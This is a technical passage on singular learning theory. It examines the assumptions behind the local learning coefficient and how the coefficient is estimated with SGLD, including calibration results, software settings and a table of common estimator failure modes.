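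The free-energy proof also uses the log-likelihood of each observation. Here that function has a corner at b = x, which Watanabe's factorisation does not allow. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* avoids this problem by assuming analytic activations. For ReLU networks, λ is often well defined, but its link to the free energy has no general proof.

Compactness matters when the best weights are infinite. Suppose the correct label is always 1 and a one-weight classifier gives it probability 1/(1 + e^(−w)). Then K(w) = log(1 + e^(−w)), which approaches zero as w grows but never reaches it. The region K ≤ ε is roughly w ≥ log(1/ε). If the prior density on positive w is e^(−w), this region has probability of about ε, so the exponent of ε is 1. If the density is 2e^(−2w), the exponent is 2, and under a normal prior the probability shrinks faster than any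 power of ε. The exponent therefore depends on the tail of the prior. Restricting the weights to a ball around the trained weights restores compactness, but K still decreases as w increases through the centre of the ball, so the centre is not a local minimum.

The proof uses the independence of the observations to apply the central limit theorem. Words in a document depend on one another, but we can treat whole documents as the observations if they are independent. Duplicates are harder to handle. If every observation appears twice in a data set of size N, the penalty still grows as λ log N, because doubling the exponent in e^(−nK) changes only a constant. But the prediction error in a regular, realizable model becomes 2λ/N, twice what the theorem gives, because half the observations add no information.

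Two recent papers weaken this assumption. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends the free-energy formula to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. Each observation is a whole episode, and different episodes may come from different policies, so the observations are independent but not identically distributed. A candidate policy's score on an old episode is the episode's regret (its shortfall from the best expected reward) multiplied by the ratio of the episode's probability under the candidate to its probability under the policy that produced it. The proof replaces the usual central limit theorem with Lyapunov's version, which allows the distributions to differ. It treats the sequence of policies as fixed in advance, whereas in real training each policy depends on earlier episodes.

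The economics paper *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (Jin, 2026) does allow such feedback. Its agent chooses among finitely many actions, sees an outcome that depends on the action, and updates by Bayes' rule. Any action the agent settles on in the long run must be a best reply to some belief concentrated on the best-fitting parameters with the smallest λ.

### When the truth lies outside the model

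Realizability holds by construction when another network of the same kind generates the training labels, as in many test experiments. Nobody expects it to hold exactly for text written by people. The theory then relies on the condition of relatively finite variance, and Lau and colleagues write that it is unclear how reasonable this condition is for real data. They add that their background assumptions are sufficient but not necessary, so the conclusion may still hold when an assumption fails.

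One part of the condition is that all the best parameters give the same distribution. This fails if a coin is fair but the model allows only a 0.4 or 0.6 probability of heads, since both values fit equally well on average. After 10,000 tosses, the difference between their log-likelihoods has a standard deviation of about 41, while the penalty for a regular one-parameter model, ½ log n, is only 4.6. Jin's supplement extends the concentration result to models in which several distributions fit equally well.

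Even if realizability held, local coefficients could still need a separate proof of the variance condition. Realizability guarantees the condition at parameters that reproduce the truth, but training may stop at a worse local minimum. Elliott and colleagues face the same problem in reinforcement learning. Their version of the condition holds at every global minimum if no episode can earn more than the best expected reward from its starting state. Deterministic environments meet this requirement when the model contains an optimal policy, but in a random environment a lucky episode can exceed the best expected reward.

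The definition of λ does not depend on any of this, because the volume law involves only the average loss. Elliott and colleagues note that the free-energy formula holds at every local minimum if one replaces the sampled loss with its average, and that their estimator targets this version. An estimate of λ can therefore be accurate even where λ does not predict the real posterior's behavior.

Jin's definition separates λ from the rest of the theory even more clearly. For a best-fitting parameter w, let V_r(ε) be the volume of the parameters within distance r of w whose K, measured from its minimum, is at most ε. Then

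λ(w) = lim_{r→0} lim inf_{ε→0} log V_r(ε) / log ε.

Constant and logarithmic factors do not affect this ratio, so it needs neither a resolution nor a multiplicity. It is defined even where no power law holds, as with K = e^(−1/w²), which gives λ = 0. Jin still assumes analyticity, compactness and Watanabe's variance condition to prove that the posterior concentrates where λ is smallest.

Jin's main example is a worker who wants to explain a poor career by ability q and circumstances c, with K = ½q²[(c − d)² + (q − c)²] for a fixed d between 0 and 1. Zero ability fits perfectly whatever the circumstances, and so does the single point q = c = d. Zero ability has λ = 1/2 and the single point has λ = 1, so the odds in favour of zero ability grow like √n.

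### More parameters than observations

Watanabe fixes the model and lets n grow, so he can neglect a term that stays bounded in n, but that term can still grow with d. Suppose a model has a million unknown means with independent normal priors, and we have a million observations of each, with noise of variance 1. The leading penalty, (d/2) log n, is 6.9 million. Reducing the prior's standard deviation from 1 to 0.1 lowers the total penalty by 2.3 million without changing λ. On AXRP, Murfet said that unknown lower-order terms could prevent the predicted phase transitions even in toy systems, so one has to check for the transitions by experiment.

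A large model also makes the training loss a poor guide to the geometry of K. In linear regression with 1,000 parameters and 100 observations in general position, the average loss has a single minimum with λ = 500. The training loss is zero on a set of dimension 900, and its volume exponent is 50 at every point there. Watanabe's theorems concern the value λ = 500, but an optimiser uses only the training loss. None of the existing finite-sample bounds on the free energy gives a usable formula for large networks.

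### A posterior is not a training run

A posterior weighs regions of parameter space by their volume, whereas gradient descent follows a single path. For K = a²b², gradient descent with tiny steps keeps a² − b² constant. A run that starts at (0.8, 0.6) therefore ends at about (0.53, 0), and a run can reach the crossing at the origin only if a and b start with equal magnitude. If the starting points are uniform on the square from −1 to 1, about 3.5 per cent of runs end within 0.1 of the crossing. But more than half of the region where K ≤ 10⁻⁸ lies within about 0.1 of the crossing, so a posterior concentrates near a point where few gradient descent runs end.

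The estimated LLC also varies with the optimiser's settings. Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, an image classifier, with different learning rates, batch sizes and momentum values. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and higher momentum all went with a lower estimated LLC and better test accuracy. This fits the idea that noisier training tends to reach degenerate solutions. But the Bayesian posterior has none of these settings, so Watanabe's theory cannot predict the size of this effect.

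It is also unclear what n should count. Elliott and colleagues count every episode the agent has seen, which is natural in reinforcement learning but works less well when a network passes over the same data many times. Even if the end points of training were distributed like a posterior, the theorem's λ/n would apply only to the averaged prediction of many networks. Levine mentions work by Khan and Rue that derives stochastic gradient descent as an approximation of a Bayesian update rule, but this approximate derivation does not establish where training runs end.

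### Noise along the set of perfect fits

Noise might do some of the work that the posterior does in theory. Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, studies the equation

dX = −β∇V(X) dt + √2 dB,

where V is the training loss on a fixed data set, with minimum value zero, and B is Brownian motion. Up to a rescaling of time, 1/β is the learning rate. Larsson starts the parameters at a perfect fit, lets β go to infinity, and works out how they should move along the set where V = 0.

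The loss V = w₁²w₂⁴ shows the mechanism. Suppose the parameters start on the axis w₁ = 0, where the local coefficient is 1/2. The loss confines w₁ to a strip whose width is proportional to 1/(√β w₂²), so the strip widens towards the crossing at w₂ = 0. The parameters move back and forth across the strip much faster than along it. Averaging over this fast motion leaves a drift of −2/w₂ along the axis, which pulls the parameters towards the crossing and whose magnitude grows without bound near it.

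Once the parameters reach the crossing, they continue along the other axis, w₂ = 0, where the coefficient is 1/4. The drift there is only −1/(2w₁), so they can pass through the crossing repeatedly, but they never return to the first axis. For a²b², both axes have the same coefficient and the crossing has the higher multiplicity, so the parameters stop at the crossing.

The process can be slow. It takes half a unit of Larsson's time on average when the parameters start on the first axis, one unit from the crossing. If the gradient noise has variance 2 in each coordinate, one unit of time corresponds to 1/η² steps at learning rate η, so the average is 500,000 steps at η = 0.001.

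For a general analytic V, Larsson divides the zero set into pieces on which λ and m are constant. On each piece, the Dirichlet forms of the noisy process (integrals that determine how a diffusion moves) converge after rescaling to those of a diffusion on that piece. Within the region under study, such a diffusion can leave its piece only by reaching a more singular one. This suggests that noisy training moves through ever more singular pieces until it would have to leave the zero set to reach another. Larsson does not prove that the trajectories themselves converge, or that the separate diffusions can be joined into a single process. In 2022, Li and colleagues had proved convergence for the easier case of a smooth zero set with a loss that rises quadratically away from it.

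Two of Larsson's assumptions can fail for real networks. He assumes that the noise is equally strong in every direction and at every point, but in ordinary training the noise comes from using small batches. If a network fits every example exactly under squared error, each example's gradient is zero, so the noise vanishes and the drift stops. The proof also depends on analyticity, so ReLU networks would need a separate theory. Weight decay is easier to include and adds a pull towards the origin along each piece.

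The other reason is the order of the limits. Watanabe lets the number of observations grow and studies the average loss, while Larsson keeps the data fixed and lets the learning rate shrink. In the regression with 1,000 parameters and 100 observations, every perfect fit is equally singular for the training loss. The preference for singular solutions in Larsson's result therefore doesn't distinguish between these fits, although some predict new data far better than others. Larsson lists connecting the two limits as an open problem. Until someone solves it, the result supports the claim that noise favours singular solutions, but not that those solutions generalise well.

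### Opposing staircases

Elliott and colleagues tested the Bayesian picture on an agent that controls a mouse looking for cheese in a small grid. The cheese was often in the top-left corner but could be anywhere. Training typically went through three stages. The mouse first moved up or left at random, then headed for the corner and took the cheese if it was on the way, and finally went straight to the cheese. Across 25 runs, the estimated LLC averaged 28, 126 and 329 in these stages, while the regret fell. With some settings, the agent skipped the middle stage.

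During the last stage, the estimate slowly declined although the policy hardly changed, as we would expect if noise moves parameters towards more singular solutions. The rising steps are weaker evidence for a Bayesian explanation, because gradient descent alone can produce a similar order of learning. Deep linear networks show this most clearly, but the local coefficient is problematic for them.

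*Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) describes how these networks train from very small initial weights. The singular value decomposition splits the target matrix into input-output patterns of different strengths. Gradient descent with tiny steps learns the strongest pattern first, and a pattern of strength σ appears at a time proportional to 1/σ. Patterns of strength 4, 2 and 1 therefore appear at times in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4. Between these times, the network stays near a saddle where it has learned the stronger patterns but not the weaker ones.

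These pauses must be at saddles rather than local minima. *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) explains, in a survey of known results, that every critical point of the loss in a deep linear network is either a global minimum or a saddle. The LLC is therefore undefined at every pause, because the low-loss volume around a saddle does not shrink to zero. The problem probably extends beyond linear networks. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) notes that researchers have seen several such steps in deep ReLU networks, although earlier theory for deep nonlinear networks required an activation differentiable at zero, which ReLU is not.

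In his open problem about saddles, "opposing staircases", Levine asks for a replacement for the LLC and for a proof or refutation that the replacement rises each time the loss drops. He suggests a two-sided exponent, based on the volume of parameters whose loss is within ε of the saddle's. This has a serious drawback, because the exponent is at most 1 however large the network is. Near a saddle, a surface of equal loss separates parameters with higher loss from those with lower loss. All parameters within a distance of order ε from that surface count towards the volume, so the volume shrinks no faster than ε. In two-layer linear networks, the exponent is exactly 1 at every one of these saddles.

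When the model is y = abx and the true function is y = x, the exponent is 1 at the starting saddle and 1/2 at the minimum, so it falls when it should rise. For two 100×100 matrices and a target with 100 patterns of different strengths, the exponent would stay at 1 through 100 saddles and then jump to 5,000 at the minimum.

One could instead apply Aoyagi's formula to a target that contains only the patterns learned so far. For the same two matrices, this gives 3,750 before any pattern is learned, 4,687.5 after 50 and 5,000 after all 100. These values rise as Levine's picture requires, but they are for a different loss from the one used in training.

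Researchers still run the estimator at such checkpoints, because the algorithm can run at any checkpoint. The estimator samples parameters from a tempered posterior, with a penalty of strength γ that keeps them near the checkpoint, and multiplies the average rise in loss by nβ. Near the starting saddle of y = abx, the loss changes by about −ab. If γ = 2nβ, the estimate is −1/3. If γ is much smaller than nβ, the samples move to the minimum, and the estimate is about −540 for n = 10,000 and β = 1/log n.

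In a large network, each direction in which the loss rises quadratically can contribute as much as 1/2 to the estimate and hide these negative contributions. A positive estimate therefore does not show that the checkpoint is a minimum. Murfet reported that the estimates jump at the expected moments in deep linear networks, so they can still be used to detect changes, but at a saddle their value depends on the choice of γ.

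## How is the coefficient estimated in a trained network?

We can't write down K for a network trained on real data, but given the weights and the data, we can compute the loss at nearby parameters. Lau and colleagues used such losses to estimate the LLC. Their estimator moves the weights at random around their trained values and measures how much the loss rises on average. The preprint appeared in 2023, and the paper followed in 2025 at AISTATS, a machine learning conference.

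Methods for estimating the coefficient replace the quantities in Watanabe's free-energy theorem with ones that a computer can calculate. Some of these replacements have been proved valid, one is conjectured to be valid, and the others have only experimental support.

### From a free energy to an average loss

Let w* be a local minimum of the average loss and let B be a small ball around it. The free energy of the ball is

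Fₙ(B) = −log ∫_B e^(−nLₙ(w)) φ(w) dw ≈ nLₙ(w*) + λ log n,

where Lₙ is the loss on the sample and λ is the LLC at w*. This step has a proof, provided that relatively finite variance holds in the ball and no minimiser there is more degenerate than w*. Solving for λ gives [Fₙ(B) − nLₙ(w*)]/log n. But no one can compute this integral for a network with millions of weights, and confining a sampler to a ball makes the task harder.

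Lau and colleagues therefore replace the ball with a Gaussian pull towards w*. The tempered posterior becomes

p(w) ∝ exp(−nβLₙ(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²).

By itself, a pull of strength γ would keep each weight within about 1/√γ of its trained value. Lau and colleagues conjecture that the coefficient under this pull equals the LLC if γ meets certain conditions, which they leave to future work. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, also use the pull and acknowledge that it falls outside Watanabe's theory, because a Gaussian has positive density at every parameter, however distant.

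The function K = w₁²w₂⁴ shows why γ must satisfy conditions. The LLC is 1/2 at the point (0, 1), but it is 1/4 one unit away, on the more degenerate axis w₂ = 0. With n = 10,000, β = 1/log n and no noise in the data, the estimator defined below gives 0.24 at (0, 1) for γ = 1 and 0.47 for γ = 100. For any fixed γ, the estimate tends to 1/4 as n grows. In this example, γ must grow at least about as fast as ½ log n for the estimate to stay local.

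The free energy is still an integral, so the next replacement uses WBIC, the mean of nLₙ under the posterior at β = 1/log n. Lau and colleagues state that Watanabe's proof extends directly to the posterior with the pull, so that WBIC and the free energy have the same leading terms. Substituting one for the other gives the estimator:

λ̂ = nβ (E[Lₙ(w)] − Lₙ(w*)), with β = 1/log n.

WBIC's random error can grow like √(log n), and dividing by log n leaves an error of order 1/√(log n). More data therefore reduces this error very slowly.

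### The formula on one weight

Suppose that there is one weight and the sampled loss is Lₙ(w) = Lₙ(0) + ½w², with w* = 0. The posterior with the pull is then a normal distribution with variance 1/(nβ + γ). The loss rises by half of that on average, so

λ̂ = ½ · nβ/(nβ + γ).

The correct value is 1/2.

| n | nβ | λ̂ with γ = 1 | λ̂ with γ = 100 | λ̂ with γ = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 21.7 | 0.478 | 0.089 | 0.011 |
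| 10,000 | 1,086 | 0.4995 | 0.458 | 0.260 |
| 1,000,000 | 72,382 | 0.49999 | 0.499 | 0.493 |

A strong pull holds the weight so close to zero that the loss barely rises. With many weights, a direction in which the loss has second derivative a contributes ½ · nβa/(nβa + γ) to the estimate, so directions whose second derivative is far below γ/(nβ) add almost nothing. A weak pull can let the sampler reach other solutions, as at (0, 1), so γ must be neither too small nor too large.

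The table uses the minimum of the sampled loss as w*, as one would after training. The theory uses the minimum of the average loss, and Lau and colleagues worried about using the same data for training and estimation. Using the same data for both does no harm in this one-weight model. At n = 10,000 with a very weak pull, using the minimum of the average loss would lower the estimate to 0.446 on average, because the sampled loss at that point is slightly above its lowest value.

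### Sampling with noisy gradient steps

Estimating the expectation in λ̂ requires samples from the posterior. SGLD produces approximate samples by repeatedly taking a gradient step and adding noise, and the step size ε controls the size of both. The algorithm needs the trained weights w*, a data set of size n, the pull strength γ, the step size ε, a batch size m and a number of steps.

1. Set β = 1/log n and start at w = w*.
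2. Draw a random batch of m examples and record the average loss on it at w.
3. Compute the gradient g of that batch loss. Add −(ε/2)[nβg + γ(w − w*)] to w, then add independent Gaussian noise of variance ε to each weight.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the chosen number of steps.
5. Discard the early losses, known as the burn-in, and average the others. Subtract the loss of w* on the full data set and multiply by nβ.

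The pseudocode that Lau and colleagues print averages every recorded loss, but their instructions and experiments discard the burn-in.

The estimate depends on the step size ε. In the one-weight model with n = 10,000, γ = 1 and exact gradients, a long chain gives 0.51 for ε = 10⁻⁴ and 0.69 for ε = 10⁻³. Above about 0.0037, each gradient step overshoots the minimum and lands farther from it than it started, so the chain diverges. With ε = 10⁻⁶ the bias from the step size is negligible, but averaging over the first 1,000 steps gives only about 0.20 because the weight has not had time to spread out.

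No theorem guarantees that SGLD samples correctly from a network's posterior. Hitchcock and Hoogland explain that the existing guarantees hold only if the gradient doesn't grow too fast far from the minimum. In a deep linear network with N layers, the loss is a polynomial of degree 2N in the weights, so the gradient grows too fast when N is above 1. For the model y = abx with a true function of zero, n = 10,000 and ε = 10⁻⁴, a chain at a = b = 7 would jump further away at each step. A chain that starts near the origin with γ = 1 will almost never get that far. This may be why local sampling works in practice, but Hitchcock and Hoogland list explaining its success as an open problem.

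Using batches saves most of the computation but introduces two approximations. First, the algorithm records the loss on a batch instead of the full loss. This estimate is unbiased because the algorithm draws the batch after the weights have reached their current values, but the formula multiplies its noise by nβ. Second, the gradients are also noisy, which changes the distribution that the chain samples. Furman and Lau (2024) acknowledge in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* that this removes the formal guarantee of unbiased sampling.

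They tested the effect on a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 20 units, using between 100 and 100,000 observations. They compared SGLD on batches of 32 with a slower method that uses the full data set and rejects some steps to correct for the step size. The two gave nearly identical estimates, which supports using batches in small networks. But both methods used the same γ, so the comparison does not test the conjecture about the pull.

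### Calibration on deep linear networks

Lau and colleagues checked the whole procedure against Aoyagi's formula, which gives exact coefficients for deep linear networks. They drew the number of layers, the widths and the weights at random. With probability one half, they also reduced each weight matrix to a random rank.

| Parameters (order of magnitude) | Hidden layers | Widths | Step size ε | Steps | n | Runs |
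|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2–5 | 5–50 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10,000 | 10⁵ | 99 |
| 10,000 | 2–10 | 5–100 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10,000 | 10⁵ | 100 |
| 100,000 | 2–10 | 50–500 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 50,000 | 10⁶ | 100 |
| 1 million | 5–20 | 100–1,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 10⁶ | 99 |
| 10 million | 2–20 | 500–2,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 10⁶ | 93 |
| 100 million | 2–40 | 500–3,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 10⁶ | 54 |

Lau and colleagues used γ = 1 and batches of 500 in every run, and discarded the first 90 per cent of each chain. They tuned the other settings once for each size class rather than for each network, and some runs failed because the chain diverged. They plot the relative errors without giving a summary number, and report that the estimates match the theoretical values for networks with up to 100 million parameters. The match was about as good when they first trained the network for 50,000 steps and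 used the resulting weights as w*.

These are favourable conditions. A network of the same kind generated the data, so the truth is realizable and relatively finite variance holds. The outputs had no added noise, so the loss at the true parameter was zero. No sampled loss could be lower, so an estimate at that parameter could not be negative.

The calibration is also a weak test of the conjecture about γ. At the largest size, the added noise alone would move a weight by only about 0.03 over the whole chain, while a pull with γ = 1 allows movements of about 1. In flat directions, the samples therefore stayed local because the chain was short, and the pull had almost no effect.

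The reference values can also be too low, because Aoyagi's formula gives the smallest coefficient among all perfect solutions and a randomly drawn solution can have a larger one. For two 2×2 matrices whose product is zero, the formula gives 3/2, but the LLC is 2 where one matrix is zero and the other is invertible. Hitchcock and Hoogland fixed this by constructing solutions whose own LLC they could calculate. They did this with up to 100 million parameters for the most degenerate solutions, but only up to about 10,000 for typical ones, because the exact calculation becomes too slow.

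In their benchmark, plain SGLD estimated the coefficient accurately at typical solutions but consistently underestimated it at the most degenerate ones. SGLD with RMSProp preconditioning, which adapts each weight's step size to the recent size of its gradients, was the best of five samplers. This helps because a single step size must be small enough for the steepest direction, which makes movement in flatter directions very slow.

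Preconditioning also helps with the rescaling symmetry of ReLU networks. Lau and colleagues rescaled adjacent layers by factors spanning eight orders of magnitude and set the step sizes by hand to compensate. The estimate changed by no more than its statistical error. The formula they print applies the preconditioning matrix only to the gradient step. A correct implementation also scales the variance of the added noise by that matrix, as Furman and Lau do.

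### ResNet18 and relative comparisons

For networks whose true coefficient is unknown, Lau and colleagues compare estimates with each other and do not interpret the absolute values. Their main example is ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs. They varied the learning rate from 0.005 to 0.2, the batch size from 16 to 1,024 and the momentum from 0 to 0.9, one at a time, with five random seeds for each setting. The training loss reached zero in most runs, but the estimated LLC still differed between them, and the settings that lowered it also raised test accuracy. Adding a penalty on large weights also lowered the estimate.

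The sampler's settings were kept fixed within each comparison, and γ was always 1. The comparisons of learning rate, batch size and momentum used ε = 2 × 10⁻⁷ and 2,500 or 3,000 steps, while the comparison of weight penalties used ε = 5 × 10⁻⁸ and 2,000 steps. The few negative or divergent estimates were removed by hand.

Fixed settings make the comparison fairer, but the differences in the estimates may still not come from λ. With 50,000 training images, β = 1/log n and the larger of the two step sizes, a direction with second derivative a takes roughly 1,100/a steps to settle. Directions with a well below 1 would not have settled after 3,000 steps, and until a direction settles, its contribution is nearly proportional to a. A lower estimate could therefore partly reflect a flatter basin with the same λ. I consider the ResNet18 results early evidence that the estimator detects something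 related to generalisation.

Another experiment compared ordinary training with entropy-SGD, an optimiser that seeks regions of low local free energy. On a ReLU network with 1.9 million parameters, entropy-SGD found solutions with lower estimates, as Lau and colleagues had predicted. The estimates were around 1,000 for both optimisers, whereas d/2 is more than 900,000.

### Current software and settings

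Most users do not write the sampler themselves. Timaeus, a research organisation that works on developmental interpretability, maintains a Python package for it called *DevInterp*. Version 2.0, from 2026, calculates the LLC with a single function, `llc()`. Its example call uses a step size of 0.001, nβ = 30, four chains and 200 draws per chain. The package now assumes a language model that predicts the next token in fixed-length sequences, although users can supply another loss. Code from version 1 tutorials needs changes because the function names and data format are different.

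The value nβ = 30 is far below the 72,382 that the original recipe gives for a million observations. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) explains that SGLD behaves better at other temperatures, and justifies using them with a theorem of Watanabe's for β = β₀/log n. That theorem holds for any constant β₀ as n grows. Keeping nβ at 30 makes β₀ shrink towards zero as n grows, so the theorem does not cover it.

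With a smaller nβ, the estimate also describes a larger region. Since λ̂ is nβ times the average rise in loss, an estimate of 60 at nβ = 30 means that the loss rose by 2 on average, which is a large increase for a language model. According to Cullen and colleagues, a larger nβ keeps the samples closer to w* and reduces bias, but the chain moves less and the estimate becomes noisier.

*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) tried a grid of values for ε and nβ on a few training runs, then used nβ = 30, ε = 5 × 10⁻⁵ and γ = 0.01 throughout. Each estimate used eight chains of 4,000 steps and discarded the first 2,500 steps of each chain. Estimating the LLC at all the checkpoints of a training run took about an hour on one TPU, a chip designed for machine learning.

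### Estimating one component, or using the variance

*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) introduced refined LLCs for studying which part of a network is changing, and applied them to the components of a small transformer. To refine the LLC by component, one samples only that component's weights and keeps the others fixed. DevInterp supports this for individual layers and attention heads.

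Refined coefficients need not add up to the coefficient of the whole network. For y = abx with a true function of zero, the LLC at the origin is 1/2. But if b is fixed at zero, a has no effect on the output, so its refined coefficient is 0. The same is true of b when a is fixed at zero.

A component can have a larger coefficient than the whole network, because freezing the other weights can raise it. *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026) estimated 116.7 for a small network and 147 for one block of it, although sampling error could also produce such a gap.

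*Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (Cai, 2026) uses the variance of the loss instead of its average rise. It builds on Imai's estimator, which in the present notation is (nβ)² times the variance of Lₙ over the samples. This estimator does not need Lₙ(w*), which helps during training, when a checkpoint may not be at a minimum. In the one-weight model it gives ½[nβ/(nβ + γ)]², so a strong pull lowers it more than it lowers the estimate based on the average. With n = 10,000 and γ = 100, the variance gives 0.42 and the average gives 0.46.

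Batch noise also inflates the variance. Cai evaluates several independent batches at each sampled point, estimates the noise variance from their spread, and subtracts it. Cai proves that the corrected variance is an unbiased estimate of the noise-free variance along the chain, whether or not the chain has converged. The corrected variance estimates λ only if the chain samples the right distribution near a minimum and nβ is large.

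The correction can be large. In networks trained on the MNIST handwritten digits, batch noise accounted for 77.5 per cent of the uncorrected variance after 40 epochs (passes through the data). Between epochs 40 and 100, the uncorrected variance fell in all five training runs, whereas the corrected value rose again after a dip in mid-training. A rise need not mean that λ increased, because the estimate also depends on the gradient of the loss. If the loss is linear with gradient g, Cai's version gives (nβ)²‖g‖²/γ and the original estimator gives the negative of this.

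## What goes wrong when the estimator is used as a black box?

The estimator multiplies the average rise in loss along an SGLD chain by nβ, so anything that changes how far the chain moves also changes λ̂. A badly tuned chain often returns a plausible number, and although most failures have a symptom, a user has to know where to look for it.

| Failure | Usual symptom | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Step too small or chain too short | Estimate too low, loss still creeping up | Double the number of steps |
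| Step too large | Estimate too high, spikes in the loss, divergence | Acceptance probability; halve the step |
| Pull γ too strong | Estimate too low, chain looks healthy | Repeat with a smaller γ |
| Chain falls into another region | Loss drops below its starting value | Plot every chain separately |
| w* lies on a slope | Negative or depressed estimate | Measure the gradient at w* |
| One setting for all checkpoints | Estimate follows the curvature of the loss | Run the checks at several checkpoints |

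### Chains that have not settled

Lau and colleagues advise users to lengthen the chain until the loss stops rising. They warn that if the loss is still rising, even slowly, the estimate can be far too low.

An example with 2,000 weights shows how slowly the estimate can rise. Suppose the loss has second derivative 1 in half of the directions and 0.001 in the others, so that λ = 1,000. With n = 10,000, β = 1/log n, γ = 1 and ε = 10⁻⁵, averaging the last 500 steps of a 5,000-step chain gives about 525. The estimated rise in loss grows by only half a per cent over those 500 steps, which looks flat on a plot. The steep directions settle within a few hundred steps, but the shallow ones need tens of thousands. A much longer chain would give about 761, and the remaining gap from 1,000 is due to the pull set by γ.

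### Step size and the acceptance probability

If the step is too large, the weights spread too widely and the estimate rises, until the chain diverges and the software returns NaN, its code for an undefined number. To detect this, Lau and colleagues borrow a quantity from an older sampler, the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA). MALA proposes a noisy gradient step from w to w′ and accepts it with probability

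min(1, π(w′) q(w|w′) / [π(w) q(w′|w)]).

Here π is the density to sample from and q(w′|w) is the density of proposing w′ from w. Rejecting the remaining proposals corrects the error that a finite step size causes. SGLD never rejects a step, so the acceptance probability is used only to gauge that error. Lau and colleagues suggest computing it at about one step in twenty and tuning the step size ε until the average is between 0.9 and 0.95.

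For a single weight with loss ½w², the ratio simplifies to exp[ε(nβ + γ)²(w² − w′²)/8], which moves away from 1 as ε grows. With n = 10,000, γ = 1 and exact gradients, a long chain gives these values:

| Step size ε | Mean acceptance probability | λ̂ (correct value 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.997 | 0.51 |
| 0.001 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| 0.002 | 0.80 | 1.09 |
| 0.003 | 0.68 | 2.70 |
| 0.004 | – | Diverges |

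Low acceptance therefore means the step is too large. The appendix to the preprint by Lau and colleagues reverses this rule: "Below this range, increase step size to avoid numerical error." Above the range, it recommends a smaller step to save computation, although the chain then needs more steps. A user who followed this advice from ε = 0.002 would raise the step to 0.003 and then to 0.004, where the chain diverges. A user who started at 0.0001 would keep shrinking the step until the chain barely left w*.

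The same appendix gives log π the wrong sign and omits the pull. Its formula for q also uses a convention in which ε is half of SGLD's ε. Someone who copies the recipe without knowing why MALA rejects steps would not notice that the acceptance rule is reversed.

The correct rule also has limits. In the table, an acceptance of 0.92 goes with an estimate that is 37 per cent too high. With a million independent weights of the same kind, the errors from each weight would multiply in the acceptance ratio, so an acceptance of 0.92 would require a much smaller step, and the bias would be only about 0.2 per cent. The range of 0.9 to 0.95 therefore suits large networks better than small test models. Acceptance also stays near 1 when a chain is far too short, so the loss plot is still needed.

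Small batches add another source of error. Coullon, South and Nemeth (2023), in *Efficient and generalizable tuning strategies for stochastic gradient MCMC*, state that the standard tuning methods, which rely on acceptance rates, cannot be used with batch gradients. They instead propose an automatic search that compares the samples with the target distribution. *Exploration of the (Non-)asymptotic Bias and Variance of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (2015) derives the long-run bias of SGLD at a fixed step size and shows that it depends on both the step size and the variance of the gradients.

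If the one-weight loss comes from a regression with noise variance 1, then at ε = 0.0001 batches of 32 raise the estimate from 0.51 to about 0.99, while batches of 500 raise it only to 0.54. Brosse, Moulines and Durmus showed in 2018 that more data need not help, because when the step size shrinks in proportion to 1/n, a common choice, the distribution that SGLD settles into departs significantly from the posterior as n grows. A practical test is to halve ε and double the number of steps. If the estimate changes much, the original setting was not good enough.

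### Pulls, falls and slopes

A strong pull is harder to notice. In the one-weight model with γ = 1,000 and ε = 0.0001, the acceptance probability is 0.99 and the loss flattens quickly, but the estimate is 0.27 instead of 0.5. Only a run with a smaller γ would reveal the problem.

With a weak pull, the chain may fall into a region of lower loss. If the loss there is lower by Δ and the local coefficient is λ′, the estimator returns about λ′ − nβΔ, from which the user can learn nothing about the coefficient at w*. In the toy model of superposition with 1,000 observations, a chain that fell from the square to the pentagon would return about 0.9, compared with 5.3 for chains that stay at the square.

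Chen and colleagues ran ten chains at each critical point and discarded any chain with more than 5 per cent of its samples below the starting loss. They chose the step sizes by hand, from 5 × 10⁻⁵ for the hexagon down to 5 × 10⁻⁷ for the most degenerate squares. They report that even the negative estimates from a single fixed setting rank the critical points correctly. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because critical points with a higher loss tend to have smaller coefficients in their model, and a chain that falls from a higher loss gives a lower estimate whatever the coefficient is.

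Negative values can also appear without a fall if w* lies on a slope, because the chain drifts downhill. The size of the error depends on the curvature in that direction. With n = 10,000 and γ = 100, a gradient of 0.01 lowers the estimate by about 1.2 in a direction with no curvature, but by 0.05 in a direction with second derivative 1. A small gradient spread over thousands of flat directions can therefore lower the estimate more than a noticeable gradient in one sharply curved direction.

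Raising γ or shortening the chain makes negative values less likely, but either change can hide the geometry the user wants to measure. For chains that fall or diverge, Lau and colleagues recommend keeping γ between 1 and 10, lowering the step size gradually and lengthening the chain to compensate.

### One setting for a whole training run

Researchers usually tune the sampler once and reuse the setting at every checkpoint so that the estimates are comparable. But the curvature of the loss changes during training, and the best step size changes with it. Consider again a model with one weight, with n = 10,000, γ = 1 and ε = 0.0001. If the second derivative of the loss rises from 1 to 10 and then to 30, the estimate rises from 0.51 to 0.69 and then to 2.7, while λ stays at 1/2. A plot of these estimates would make the model appear to be growing more complex.

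Retuning at every checkpoint can itself change the estimate. A reasonable compromise is to choose a step size that works at the sharpest checkpoint, run the chain long enough for the flattest one, and record the acceptance probability and plot the loss throughout.

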